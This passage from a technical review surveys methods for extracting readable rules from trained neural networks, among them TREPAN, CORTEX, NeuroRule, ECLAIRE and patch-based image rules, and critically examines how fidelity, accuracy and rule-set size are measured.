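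Thrun had already objected to requiring special designs when he introduced validity interval analysis. He wrote that this would exclude most existing networks, because hardly anyone had built them with rules in mind. He added that it would discourage networks that spread a concept over many hidden units, a property that many researchers credit for their ability to generalise. The good results of TT-rules on tabular data weaken the second objection, at least for data of that kind, but the first still stands. A new network with readable units might be a better basis for a bank's future decisions, but its rules would not explain why the bank refused someone a loan last year. An auditor may also lack the data needed to train a replacement.

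For an existing ReLU network with about ten hidden units, the auditor can extract exact rules in seconds. Extracting the full set of rules is unrealistic with 30 units, where EC-DT needed 24 days, but the auditor can still get the exact rule for one refused applicant. Thrun doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into rules that are both accurate and compact, and suggested that the best description of a complex network may be the network itself.

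## What can be done when the network is too large to read?

Exact extraction becomes impractical at a modest size. If EC-DT's running time kept doubling with each hidden unit, a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units would take about 17,000 years. Retraining such a network for sparsity may make it readable, but the rules then describe the retrained network. Rules for the original must be approximate. One can train a surrogate on the network's predictions, or extract rules layer by layer and tolerate some error at each step.

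### TREPAN: growing a tree with queries

A decision-tree learner divides the data at every split, so it has less and less to work with as the tree grows. If each split halves the cases, 1,000 training cases leave about 16 for a node six levels down, which is too few to choose the next split reliably. A surrogate need not run out of data, because the network can label any number of new inputs. Craven and Shavlik built TREPAN around this idea:

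1. Estimate how the values of each input are distributed in the training data.
2. At each node, collect the training cases that reach it. If there are too few, generate more by drawing values from the estimated distributions, subject to the conditions on the path to the node. Label them all with the network's predictions.
3. Choose the condition that best separates the network's classes, then try to improve it by extending it to an M-of-N condition.
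4. If nearly all the cases at a node belong to one class, make it a leaf. Otherwise, split it and add the new nodes to a queue.
5. Expand the node with the highest priority next, until the tree reaches the size that the user has set.

The priority in step 5 is:

```
priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)
```

Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those cases for which the node's majority class matches the network's prediction. The node's priority is reach × (1 − fidelity), which is the share of all cases on which the tree would contradict the network if the node stayed a leaf. A node with a reach of 30% and a fidelity of 90% has a priority of 0.03, so it is split before a node with a reach of 5% and a fidelity of 50%, which has a priority of 0.025. TREPAN therefore makes the most useful splits first, and a user who stops it early still gets a reasonable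 small tree.

The generated cases can be unrealistic. If TREPAN draws each value separately, it may query the network about a 25-year-old who has owned a house for 30 years. The network will still return a class, and the tree may use splits to imitate its output for people who don't exist. Lal and Mithal's simplified version avoids this by leaving out the queries, but it also loses the method's main advantage.

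Kopanja and colleagues included TREPAN in their comparison of six extractors. On networks with two hidden layers, its fidelity ranged from 41% to 99% and was lower than that of the other three tree-based methods on all eight datasets. But the reported sizes of its trees look wrong. The average number of rules is between 1,505 and 1,530 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of 885 each time, and the average rises slightly from each dataset to the next in alphabetical order. Failing to reset a counter between the 100 runs would produce this pattern. If that is what happened, the real trees had only about two to six rules, which would also explain the low fidelity on harder datasets.

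Their own method, CORTEX, grows a surrogate tree that pays more attention to rare classes. By default, the cost of mistaking a case of class i for class j depends on the numbers of cases N in the two classes:

```
cost = (Nᵢ + Nⱼ) / Nᵢ
```

With 100 cases in the rare class and 900 in the common one, the penalty is 10 for a mistake on a rare case and 1.11 for a mistake on a common case. Suppose a leaf contains 10 rare cases and 60 common ones. The total penalty is 100 for labelling it "common" and about 67 for labelling it "rare", so CORTEX labels it "rare", although the network put six in seven of these cases in the common class. This helps readers find the conditions behind rare predictions, but it lowers fidelity.

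CORTEX needed 10 to 53 rules on average, depending on the dataset, while an ordinary tree needed 16 to 175. CORTEX's fidelity was between 84% and 99.9%, and the ordinary tree's was exactly 100% on all eight datasets. Such a score is hardly possible on new cases, which supports the suspicion that Kopanja and colleagues tested the surrogates on the same cases they had used to build them.

### NeuroRule (2026): evolving rules to match a network

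Evolutionary search can change any part of a rule set at any time, whereas a tree learner never revises an early split, even if a different one would have led to a better tree. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses evolutionary search to imitate networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLU units. The method is unrelated to the 1995 method of the same name.

The search starts with 100 rule sets and runs for 200 generations. In each generation, it combines parts of existing rule sets and makes random changes, such as moving a threshold or adding a rule. It discards changes that create contradictions, such as "age under 20 and age over 30". A rule set's score is the share of cases on which it predicts the same class as the network. Kodavanti and colleagues call this score accuracy, but other papers call it fidelity.

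The rules can be harder to read than ordinary conjunctive rules. A condition may multiply an input by a constant, raise it to a power, or compare it with another input. Several rules can also hold for the same case. Each then adds a weight to its class, and the class with the highest total is the prediction.

Kodavanti and colleagues used three medical datasets, on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained each network only on cases from the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data, and kept the cases with extreme values for a separate test. The accuracies, averaged over ten runs, were:

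| Dataset and training range | Network, inside | Rules, inside | Network, outside | Rules, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 90.9% |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 88.7% | 93.8% |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 92.5% | 89.9% | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| Heart disease, 80% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| Heart disease, 90% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 74.4% | 84.4% |
| Heart disease, 95% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 71.9% | 85.7% |
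| Diabetes, 80% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Diabetes, 90% | 72.6% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| Diabetes, 95% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.7% | 70.8% |

Inside the training range, the network was more accurate than the rules on eight of the nine splits, all but the 80% split of the heart data. Outside that range, it was more accurate only on the 95% splits of the breast cancer and diabetes data. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules capture general principles, while the network also fits noise. The shape of the rules probably matters too, because once a value has passed the last threshold in a rule, moving further doesn't change the rule's output, whereas the output of a ReLU network can keep rising or falling.

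The rules' good results outside the training range count against them as an explanation of the network. On the 95% split of the heart data, the rules were 13.8 percentage points more accurate than the network, so their predictions must have differed from the network's for at least 13.8% of those patients. On the 80% split of the breast cancer data, they must have differed for at least 15%.

The search maximises fidelity, but the paper does not report fidelity figures. Fidelity can be calculated for one split, because the network made no mistakes on the breast cancer cases inside the 80% range. Each error the rules made on those cases was also a disagreement with the network, so their fidelity was 94.7%.

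When the same search program learned from the true labels, its rule sets had lower inside accuracy on seven of the nine splits and lower outside accuracy on eight. The differences were mostly one to three percentage points. Kodavanti and colleagues think the network smooths out errors in the labels and so gives the search a clearer target.

### Fewer conditions, and no original data

When fidelity was the only objective, the rule sets had between 39 and 197 conditions on average. In a second experiment, the search also tried to keep the number of conditions low. It kept a rule set only if no other was at least as good on both counts and better on one. For example, rule sets with 92% fidelity and 5 conditions and with 93% and 9 conditions can both stay, but one with 91% and 7 conditions has to go. The average numbers of conditions for the three splits were:

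| Dataset | Fidelity only (80% / 90% / 95%) | Fidelity and conciseness (80% / 90% / 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 39 / 73 / 64 | 1.5 / 1.9 / 2.5 |
| Heart disease | 132 / 75 / 117 | 7.0 / 6.5 / 5.1 |
| Diabetes | 103 / 101 / 197 | 5.8 / 13.9 / 10.1 |

The second objective made the rule sets 7 to 39 times smaller, and accuracy hardly changed. Of the 18 accuracies inside and outside the training range, eight rose, nine fell and one stayed the same, none changing by more than about two percentage points. This is a strong result, but it does not support the paper's claim that the concise rules generally performed better. Kodavanti and colleagues also picked each concise rule set by its accuracy inside the training range, an accuracy they define on test cases, so the reported accuracies inside that range may be slightly too high.

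They also write that rules learned from the network were consistently shorter than rules learned from the true labels, but with the conciseness objective they were shorter on six of the nine splits. On the 90% split of the diabetes data, the rules from the network had 13.9 conditions, compared with 7.5 for those from the labels.

The third experiment assumed that the original data were no longer available. The search used random inputs within the range of each feature, labelled by the network. Inside the training range, the rules were between 0.7 and 7.5 percentage points less accurate than in the first experiment, and 3.8 points less accurate on average. Outside it, they lost up to 4.6 points. The largest loss was on the 95% split of the breast cancer data, where accuracy fell from 89.9% to 82.4%.

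Kodavanti and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to regions where the network had little training data and its predictions are unreliable. Random inputs fall into these regions far more often than real patients do, so the rules reproduce the network's behavior there. The rules may still match the network well overall, but fewer of their conditions concern real patients, and a doctor who reads them cannot tell which rules describe impossible patients.

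### A small tree followed by rule selection

*From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) describes another pipeline, which trains a surrogate tree on the network's predictions and then selects the most important rules. The tree is built with CART, a standard tree learner that chooses each split to make the two resulting groups as uniform in class as possible. Each path from the root to a leaf becomes a rule, which gave 14 rules for breast cancer and 31 for diabetes.

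They then tried three ways of choosing which rules to keep. The first was ablation, removing rules and measuring the accuracy of the rest. For breast cancer, they tested all 469 single rules, pairs and triples. The second was to rank rules by the importance of their features in the tree and then run more ablation tests. The third used Shapley values, a measure from game theory that statisticians usually apply to features.

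Here the rules are the players. The Shapley value of a rule is the average change in the model's output when the rule joins a subset of the others, over all subsets. Suppose two rules always hold for the same cases and predict the same class. Removing either of them alone makes no difference, so ablation of single rules would call both redundant, while Shapley values divide the credit between them. The accuracies were:

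| Model | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 89% (14 rules) | 72% (31 rules) |
| After ablation | 92% (11 rules) | 73% (28 rules) |
| Selected by feature importance | 90% (5 rules) | 66% (11 rules) |
| Selected by Shapley values | 92% (4 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

Most of the rules were therefore unnecessary. For breast cancer, the accuracy of the full set depended mainly on one rule for benign tumours, and fell from 89% to 36% without it.

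The rules cannot all be complete paths through one tree, because every path includes the input that the tree tests first, yet one rule for breast cancer tests only the texture measurement and another tests only the fractal dimension. If they were complete paths, each case would follow exactly one, the rules could not conflict, and removing some of them should not improve accuracy. The extraction software probably wrote an ordered list, in which later rules omit conditions that earlier ones have already settled. The compiled model checks all the rules at once, so the shortened rules may apply to cases they were not meant to cover. If so, the selection improved accuracy partly by removing errors that the translation had introduced.

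The selection also appears to have used the test data. Alsowail and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, and they define accuracy on test cases. For breast cancer, all the accuracies they list for single-rule ablations correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 171, which is 30% of the 569 tumours and a typical test-set size. The rise from 89% to 92% then means that the best of 469 combinations classified five or six more tumours correctly, and all the combinations were tried on those same tumours. Some of this gain is likely to be luck, and a separate validation set would have shown how much.

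Shapley values are less exposed to this problem because they depend on the model's output, not on the true labels, although the test accuracy may still have influenced the choice of how many rules to keep. The four-rule model for breast cancer is encouraging, but it needs to be tested on new cases.

Alsowail and colleagues also define fidelity but do not report a figure for it. Based on the reported accuracies, the full rule set could agree with the network on 83% to 95% of breast cancer cases. For diabetes, the range is wider, from 49% to 95%, because both make many mistakes. The paper emphasises that the compiled model is certain to follow its rules, but this does not guarantee that it matches the original network.

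### DeepRED and ECLAIRE: extraction layer by layer

Surrogates ignore what the network has computed in its hidden layers, which may be just what a simple tree cannot find from the inputs. DeepRED uses the hidden layers and works backwards from the output. It first fits decision trees that predict each class from the activations of the last hidden layer. It then replaces every condition on those activations with rules about the layer before, and continues until only inputs remain. For example, one intermediate rule might be:

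```
IF h₁ > 0.5 AND h₂ ≤ 0.2 THEN y
```

Substitution requires trying every combination of rules, as in NeuroRule (1995). Three rules for the first condition and four for the second give 12 combinations, and the next layer multiplies that number again, so the running time grows exponentially.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this multiplication by replacing all the conditions of a rule together. Their method, ECLAIRE, does the following for each hidden layer:

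1. Run the training cases through the network, and record the activations of this layer and the class that the network predicts.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the class from these activations, and turn it into intermediate rules.
3. For each intermediate rule, mark every training case "yes" if all the conditions of the rule hold, and "no" otherwise.
4. Fit a second tree that predicts this answer directly from the inputs. Each path that ends in "yes" becomes a final rule for the class of the intermediate rule.

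In the example, ECLAIRE would fit a single tree to predict whether h₁ > 0.5 and h₂ ≤ 0.2 both hold. If five of the tree's paths end in "yes", they give five rules. ECLAIRE combines the rules from all the layers into one set and predicts the class with the most votes. Because it relates each layer directly to the inputs, errors from one layer don't build up in the next. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove that, with the tree learner C5.0, the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of layers and the cube of the number of training cases.

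In 2021 they compared the two methods on a laptop from 2016, using a slightly improved version of DeepRED. They also included a plain surrogate, a C5.0 tree that learned from the network's predictions on the training cases. The results are averages over five test sets:

| Task | Hidden units per layer | Surrogate: fidelity / rules / time | DeepRED: fidelity / rules / time | ECLAIRE: fidelity / rules / time |
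|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 64, 32, 16 | 53.0% / 1 / 0.2 s | 88.1% / 9,150 / 391 s | 91.4% / 87 / 4 s |
| Tumour receptor type | 128, 16 | 93.0% / 22 / 21 s | 92.3% / 4,141 / 329 s | 94.7% / 48 / 61 s |
| Tumour tissue type | 128, 16 | 89.3% / 13 / 17 s | 89.3% / 599 / 523 s | 89.4% / 30 / 54 s |
| MAGIC | 64, 32, 16 | 85.4% / 58 / 3 s | 81.0% / 5,143 / 708 s | 87.4% / 396 / 58 s |
| MiniBooNE | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 94.1% / 151 / 87 s | 86.4% / 263 / 3,983 s | 94.6% / 1,485 / 2,931 s |
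| Letters | 128, 64 | 60.3% / 468 / 5 s | 4.1% / 16,203 / 2,849 s | 55.7% / 1,219 / 473 s |

MAGIC and MiniBooNE are particle physics datasets. ECLAIRE was faster than DeepRED and had higher fidelity on every task. It also produced fewer rules on all but MiniBooNE, where DeepRED finished within the six-hour limit only with heavily simplified trees. DeepRED's rule count also varied more on XOR, where its standard deviation was about 16,000, larger than the average count, while ECLAIRE's was 16. Earlier work attributed such variation to the networks' random starting weights. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think it comes from the multiplication, which turns small differences between trees into large differences between rule sets.

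ECLAIRE compares less favourably with the plain surrogate. On the two tumour tasks and the two physics tasks, its fidelity was 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points higher, but it needed two to ten times as many rules. On Letters, where the network has to recognise 26 letters, the surrogate had fewer rules and higher fidelity. With so many classes, few training cases satisfy any one intermediate rule, which makes the second tree hard to fit. A variant that treats the inputs as an additional layer reached 64.7% with 1,842 rules. The network was 95% accurate, so none of these rule sets is very useful for explaining it.

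XOR is the exception, by design. The data have ten random features between 0 and 1, and the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. Neither feature predicts the class on its own, so a tree learner finds no useful first split, and the C5.0 surrogate returned only a default class. The network had already combined the two features in its hidden layers, so ECLAIRE could extract the combination from the activations, and its rules rarely used the other eight features. Using the hidden activations is clearly worthwhile if the classes depend on such interactions. The comparison doesn't show whether TREPAN could have found them with extra queries.

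ECLAIRE also has a setting that limits how far its trees grow, and the best value differs from task to task. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report the best rule set they found for each method, so a user with less time for tuning should expect worse results. Using only half of the training cases roughly halved the running time and the number of rules, and lowered fidelity by no more than half a percentage point.

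### Thousands of rules for images

The methods so far produce conditions on inputs that have names, such as a blood pressure or the activity of a gene. In an image, the inputs are pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel means little by itself. In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (2025), Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues therefore also allow conditions on small square patches of the image. They first train a network to guess the class from a single patch of 7 × 7 or 8 × 8 pixels. A second, much larger network then makes the prediction from these guesses and the image.

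To extract rules, the method rounds each input of the second network to one of 100 levels. For every training image, it then builds a rule by repeatedly adding the condition that raises fidelity the most. Finally, it keeps the rules that cover the most images until every training image has one. The results come from a single run on each of three datasets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs in ten classes such as trucks and horses, and FER2013 of faces that are either happy or not:

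| | MNIST | FER2013 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1,825 | 7,277 | 22,233 |
| Conditions per rule | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Training images covered per rule | 473 | 23 | 6 |
| Test images that no rule covers | 2.1% | 16.0% | 24.4% |
| Reported fidelity | 99.1% | 91.5% | 76.6% |
| Extraction time on 48 processors | 8 hours | 7 hours | 52 hours |

Digits are usually centered and similar in size, so one rule can cover hundreds of them. The objects in CIFAR-10 vary in size, angle and position, and the method needed twelve times as many rules for them even though the training set is smaller. An average CIFAR-10 rule covers six of the 50,000 training images, so it is closer to a description of a few pictures than to a general statement about a class such as trucks.

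The reported fidelity is also too high, because Boutay and colleagues count every image that no rule covers as an agreement with the network. Without those images, fidelity falls to about 69% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on FER2013, and stays at 99% on MNIST. They propose extracting a new rule on demand for each uncovered image, which gives a reader an explanation for every image but makes the rule set even longer.

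### Conditions that have no name

Some of the MNIST rules make intuitive sense. One rule for the digit 9 requires three patches around the loop to look like parts of a 9 and a patch near the bottom not to look like part of an 8. But "looks like part of a 9" means the patch network gives the class 9 a high enough probability, and the patch network is unexplained. On single patches, it was right only 51% of the time for MNIST and 33% for CIFAR-10. One CIFAR-10 rule for trucks requires a patch on the front of the truck to look like a frog, probably because of its colours, and a person cannot check that condition by looking at the picture.

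Other methods use the network's own learned features as conditions. An image network contains filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond to a particular pattern. ERIC, the method of Townsend and colleagues, reduces each filter to on or off, extracts rules that link the filters, and leaves it to people to name them. NeSyFOLD also turns the filters of the last such layer into on/off conditions but automates the naming, as Boutay and colleagues explain. An invented example shows the two stages:

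```
IF filter 12 AND NOT filter 40   THEN bedroom
IF bed AND NOT sink              THEN bedroom
```

The second line is far easier to read, but NeSyFOLD can match filters to beds and sinks only if someone has already marked those objects in a set of images. Most image datasets have no such markings. If nobody marked curtains, no filter can be labelled "curtain", even if it responds to curtains more than to anything else.

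A filter, like the hidden units Craven described, may not correspond to any single concept. One reason, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), is that networks often pack more features into a layer than it has units. That review mainly concerns language models, but NeSyFOLD likewise allows a filter to have more than one label. A condition such as "bed or window or striped shirt" may be accurate, but it gives the reader little idea of why the network chose "bedroom".

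Names matter less if only a machine has to run the rules, because a chip can evaluate an unnamed weighted sum even if a doctor would not know what it meant. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a compact network to imitate a larger one and then turns it into rules for small, low-power chips. The compact network's activation functions are curves with several peaks and troughs, and it learns their shape in training. The curves divide the range of a unit's weighted sum into sections, each of which can serve as a condition in a rule. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points, and the rules needed up to 89% fewer of the chip's arithmetic units.

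Naming filters adds an error that the usual fidelity figure leaves out. Suppose filter 12 is on in 1,000 images, but only 850 of them show a bed. A rule that uses the filter can match the network perfectly, but people who apply the rule with "bed" in place of the filter will get some of the other 150 wrong. To measure the fidelity of the rule as people read it, someone would have to look at the images, decide whether each named condition holds, and compare the class the rule then gives with the network's prediction.

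## How are accuracy, fidelity and size measured?

Accuracy, fidelity and the number of rules each depend on which cases the researchers count, how they treat cases that no rule covers, and what a trivial rule would have scored on the same data.

### A sound test

Rules usually match a network better on the cases used to extract them than on new ones. A sound test therefore scores both the network and the rules on cases that were not used for training or extraction. A single split of the data can give a good score by chance, so the test should use several. In tenfold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once.

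In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) trained a network and fitted a decision tree to its predictions on the training cases. They did this ten times for each of 25 two-class datasets, which had between 155 and 2,109 cases. On the test cases, average accuracy was 80.6% for the network and 77.9% for the tree, and the tree's fidelity averaged 88.3%. Fidelity ranged from 71.5% on a sonar dataset to 98.1% on the Haberman dataset.

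Fidelity can be estimated for each leaf of such a tree as the share of training cases in the leaf for which the network predicted the leaf's class. These estimates were too high by six percentage points on average, and by 19 points on the sonar data.

Bologna and Hayashi (2018) found in *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* that researchers had very seldom used tenfold cross-validation when extracting rules from single networks. Their method guarantees 100% fidelity only on the training cases. If rules for different classes apply to a new case, the method keeps only those that agree with the network's prediction. This is reasonable for explaining a prediction, but part of the resulting agreement comes from using the network's own answer to select the rules.

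In their comparison, Kopanja and colleagues almost certainly scored the trees on the cases used to build them, rather than on separate test cases. This would explain why the ordinary tree has perfect fidelity and why its accuracy equals the network's test accuracy to three decimal places on every dataset.

A test also needs a baseline, usually a tree trained directly on the true labels. If this tree is as accurate as the extracted rules, someone who only wants a readable model doesn't need the network. The baseline is just as useful for judging fidelity. In Lal and Mithal's experiment on the Adult data, a tree trained on the labels matched the network almost as often as one trained on the network's predictions. Most of that agreement arose because the tree and the network had learned from the same data. Johansson and colleagues do not include such a baseline, although they cite earlier studies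 in which extracted trees were often more accurate than ordinary ones.

### What fidelity guarantees about accuracy

Fidelity limits how far the accuracy of the rules can be from that of the network. The cases on which the two disagree fall into three groups:

```
a = share of cases where the rules are right and the network is wrong
b = share of cases where the network is right and the rules are wrong
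c = share of cases where both are wrong but predict different classes

1 − fidelity                             =  a + b + c
accuracy of rules − accuracy of network  =  a − b
```

The two accuracies differ by |a − b|, which is at most a + b + c, and that sum equals 1 − fidelity.

Suppose there are two classes, the network is 94% accurate and the rules have a fidelity of 90%, so they disagree with the network on 10% of cases. In the worst case, the network is right on all of these, and the accuracy of the rules is 94% − 10% = 84%. In the best case, the rules correct all the network's errors, which make up 6% of cases. The network is then right on the other 4% of cases where they disagree, so the accuracy of the rules is at most 94% + 6% − 4% = 96%.

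With two classes, c is zero, because two wrong answers are always the same. One can then calculate a from the published figures:

```
a = ½ × (1 − fidelity + accuracy of rules − accuracy of network)
```

For the averages of Johansson and colleagues, this gives ½ × (11.7% − 2.7%) = 4.5%. The networks were wrong on 19.4% of the cases. The trees corrected the networks on 4.5% of all cases and repeated their errors on 14.9%, so they repeated about 77% of the errors. On the sonar data they repeated only about half. Anyone using a tree to find out why a network makes mistakes should check the share of errors it repeats as well as its overall fidelity.

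The accuracies of a network and its extracted rules are a poor substitute for a measurement of fidelity, as with the rules of Alsowail and colleagues. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports an accuracy of 96.3% for a network and 94% for the rules extracted from it, and treats the rules' high accuracy as a sign of high fidelity. Given these two accuracies, the fidelity could be anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7%.

### The score of a constant rule

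If a network predicts "no default" for 90% of a bank's customers, a rule that always predicts "no default" has a fidelity of 90%, even though it has no conditions and explains nothing.

Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, have a real case of this in a dataset of Taiwanese credit card clients. RxREN extracted a single rule, which covered every client and always predicted the same class. Its fidelity was 92.5%. The other methods look different beside this figure:

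| Method | Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| RxREN | 1 | 92.5% |
| TREPAN | 3 | 92.5% |
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 2,885 | 94.2% |
| REFNE | 8,467 | 81.9% |

TREPAN's rules had 12 conditions on average, but they were no more faithful than the constant rule. REFNE did worse with more than 8,000 rules. C4.5Rule-PANE reduced the disagreement from 7.5% to 5.8%, which is 22% of what the constant rule had left unexplained. This percentage is more informative than the raw fidelity:

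```
share explained = (fidelity − fidelity of constant rule) / (1 − fidelity of constant rule)
```

A constant rule can also have very low fidelity. On a bank marketing dataset, both of RxREN's rules predicted the class that the network rarely chose, so their fidelity was 7%. A constant rule for the other class would have scored about 93%. Reporting fidelity separately for each class would reveal constant rules, because they score 100% on one class and 0% on the others.

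### The fidelity–accuracy dilemma

When the network is wrong about a case, the rules can't both match the network's output and be right. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this the fidelity–accuracy dilemma. In his earlier work, one setting of an algorithm had given rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another had given the reverse. The standard criteria from the 1995 taxonomy included both fidelity and accuracy, so he could not use them to choose between the settings.

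Zhou argued that researchers had confused two goals. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce an accurate and readable model, and the network is only a tool for obtaining it. The rules should then be judged on accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand a particular network, so fidelity should replace accuracy. Zhou considered the first goal the main one, because people choose neural networks for their accuracy and would use another method if it were more accurate.

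Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, agrees that there is no coherent compromise between the two. If the goal is to understand the network, he considers it a bad result for the rules to be more accurate than the network, because they may hide its weaknesses. For example, the rules of NeuroRule (2026) were often more accurate than the network outside its training range.

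Zhou is right about what to optimise, but "dilemma" overstates the conflict between fidelity and accuracy. The two conflict only on the cases that the network gets wrong, which are 6% of the total if the network is 94% accurate. On all the others, matching the network more closely also makes the rules more accurate. Vilone and Longo found a strong correlation between fidelity and accuracy across their results, which they attribute to most of their networks being right on more than 70% of cases. The choice between the two goals therefore matters mainly when the rules already match the network well.

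Leaving accuracy out of the evaluation would also lose information. With two classes, someone who wants to understand the network needs the rules' accuracy to calculate how many of the network's errors the rules repeat, unless the researchers report that number.

### Fidelity on which cases?

A single percentage doesn't show where the rules fail. Johansson and colleagues therefore give each leaf of the tree its own fidelity, with an interval that shows how certain the estimate is. They use a technique called Venn–Abers prediction:

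1. Train the network on two thirds of the training data, and fit a tree to its predictions.
2. Run the remaining third through both models, and record the tree's estimate and the network's class for each case.
3. Add the new case to these records twice, once as if the network had put it in the first class and once as if it had put it in the second. Each time, fit a curve that converts the tree's estimates into probabilities.
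4. Use the two probabilities for the new case as the ends of the interval.

On average, the estimates went from six percentage points too high to 0.7 points too low. In one application, a network with five hidden layers predicted whether a molecule blocks a certain liver enzyme. For molecules that do not dissolve easily in fat, the tree predicted "no" with a fidelity between 96% and 100%. For another group, the interval was 45% to 66%, so a chemist would know not to rely on the tree for those molecules.

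The interval gives the rate at which the tree and the network agree on similar cases, but it doesn't show whether they agree on a particular one. Johansson and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a user would always know exactly how well the tree matches the network for every case. The method also leaves less data for training. But it compares the tree with the network's predictions, not the true labels, so someone with an existing network could use new, unlabeled cases.

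Test cases are harder to choose if the model's decisions affect what it sees next, as in the programs Bewley discusses, which control a car or play a game. A surrogate that steers slightly differently soon reaches situations that the original never encounters, so its fidelity depends on which of the two is driving during the test. In one of Bewley's examples, the largest decision trees matched a driving program on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

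Rules can also give the right predictions for the wrong reasons. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), which explains models made of many decision trees, therefore measures two kinds of fidelity. External fidelity compares the predictions, while internal fidelity includes checking whether the rules use the original model's most important features.

### "Faithful to What?"

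Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examines what high fidelity implies about a surrogate's accuracy when the model predicts a number instead of a class. For each dataset, he trained a neural network, a linear model on the true values (the baseline), and a linear surrogate on the network's predictions. He measures fidelity with a "linearity score":

```
λ = 1 − (mean squared difference between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's output)
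```

A score of 1 means that the surrogate matches the network perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the network's average output. The accuracy measure, R², works in the same way but uses the true values. Eshbaugh gives both for a synthetic curve and for a dataset of medical insurance costs:

| Dataset | λ | R² of baseline | R² of network | R² of surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
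| Synthetic curve, x·sin(x) | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The first row is a check that the score is low when no straight line can fit the network. The second row gives the main result, which is that the surrogate matched the network closely but predicted costs less accurately than a linear model trained without using the network.

The third dataset concerns house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of incomes and tested them on that range and on the top and bottom 10%. Fidelity, measured by λ, was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top ranges, but the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle and 0.086 smaller at the top, where the network's own error had almost doubled. At the bottom, λ fell to 0.29.

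The general point is sound, but the insurance result is surprising. If both linear models are least-squares fits, the gap between 0.78 and 0.67 means that most of the network's error was a linear function of the inputs. Adding a linear correction would have raised the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. This calculation is exact only for the data used to fit the models, but a network this easy to correct would be unusual, so the experiment needs repeating. Eshbaugh also writes that surrogates did worse than linear baselines in several cases, but his tables show only this one.

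In classification, a surrogate with 95% fidelity disagrees with the network on 5% of cases, so it can be up to five percentage points less accurate. A loss within this limit can often erase the network's accuracy advantage over other methods. The networks of Lu and colleagues, for example, were on average only 0.4 points more accurate than C4.5.

### Size, coverage, overlap and consistency

The average number of conditions per rule can be a misleading measure of size because it gives every rule the same weight. Suppose one rule has a single condition and covers 90% of cases, and nine rules with nine conditions each cover the rest. The average rule has 8.2 conditions, but the explanation for a case has only 1.8 on average. Alex Freitas proposed a measure similar to this second average, which Bologna and Hayashi mention under the name "prediction-explanation size".

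Tree size can mean the number of leaves or the number of nodes. A tree with ten leaves, and so ten rules, has 19 nodes if every split has two branches. Johansson and colleagues report an average size of 41.8 without saying which they counted, so the average tree had either about 42 rules or about 21.

Coverage, or completeness, is the share of cases to which at least one rule applies. Researchers treat the remaining cases in different ways:

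- Vilone and Longo count them as disagreements with the network.
- Boutay and colleagues, whose image rules appear in the previous section, count them as agreements.
- Bologna and Hayashi use the network's own answer.
- Gamal El-Din and colleagues report the accuracy on covered cases separately from the total.

A method can look good or poor depending on whether fidelity is measured over all cases or only those its rules cover. On a dataset about room occupancy, REFNE's rules agreed with the network on 99.6% of the cases they covered, but they covered only 69.9% of cases, so fidelity over the whole dataset was 69.6%. Neither fidelity figure alone shows that the rules were reliable but incomplete.

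Overlap is the share of cases to which two rules both apply, averaged over all pairs of rules. If the three pairs among three rules overlap on 10%, 20% and 0% of cases, the overlap is 10%. Rules from complete paths through a tree never overlap. Overlap does little harm if the rules predict the same class, but the measure doesn't distinguish this from a conflict. A related measure is the share of classes that have at least one rule. On a dataset of the 26 capital letters, RxREN produced one rule, so 25 letters had none.

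*Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) applies the consistency criterion from the 1995 taxonomy to trees extracted from networks that differ only in their training run. One way to calculate consistency is to count the test cases on which the rule sets from two runs agree, then average over all pairs of runs.

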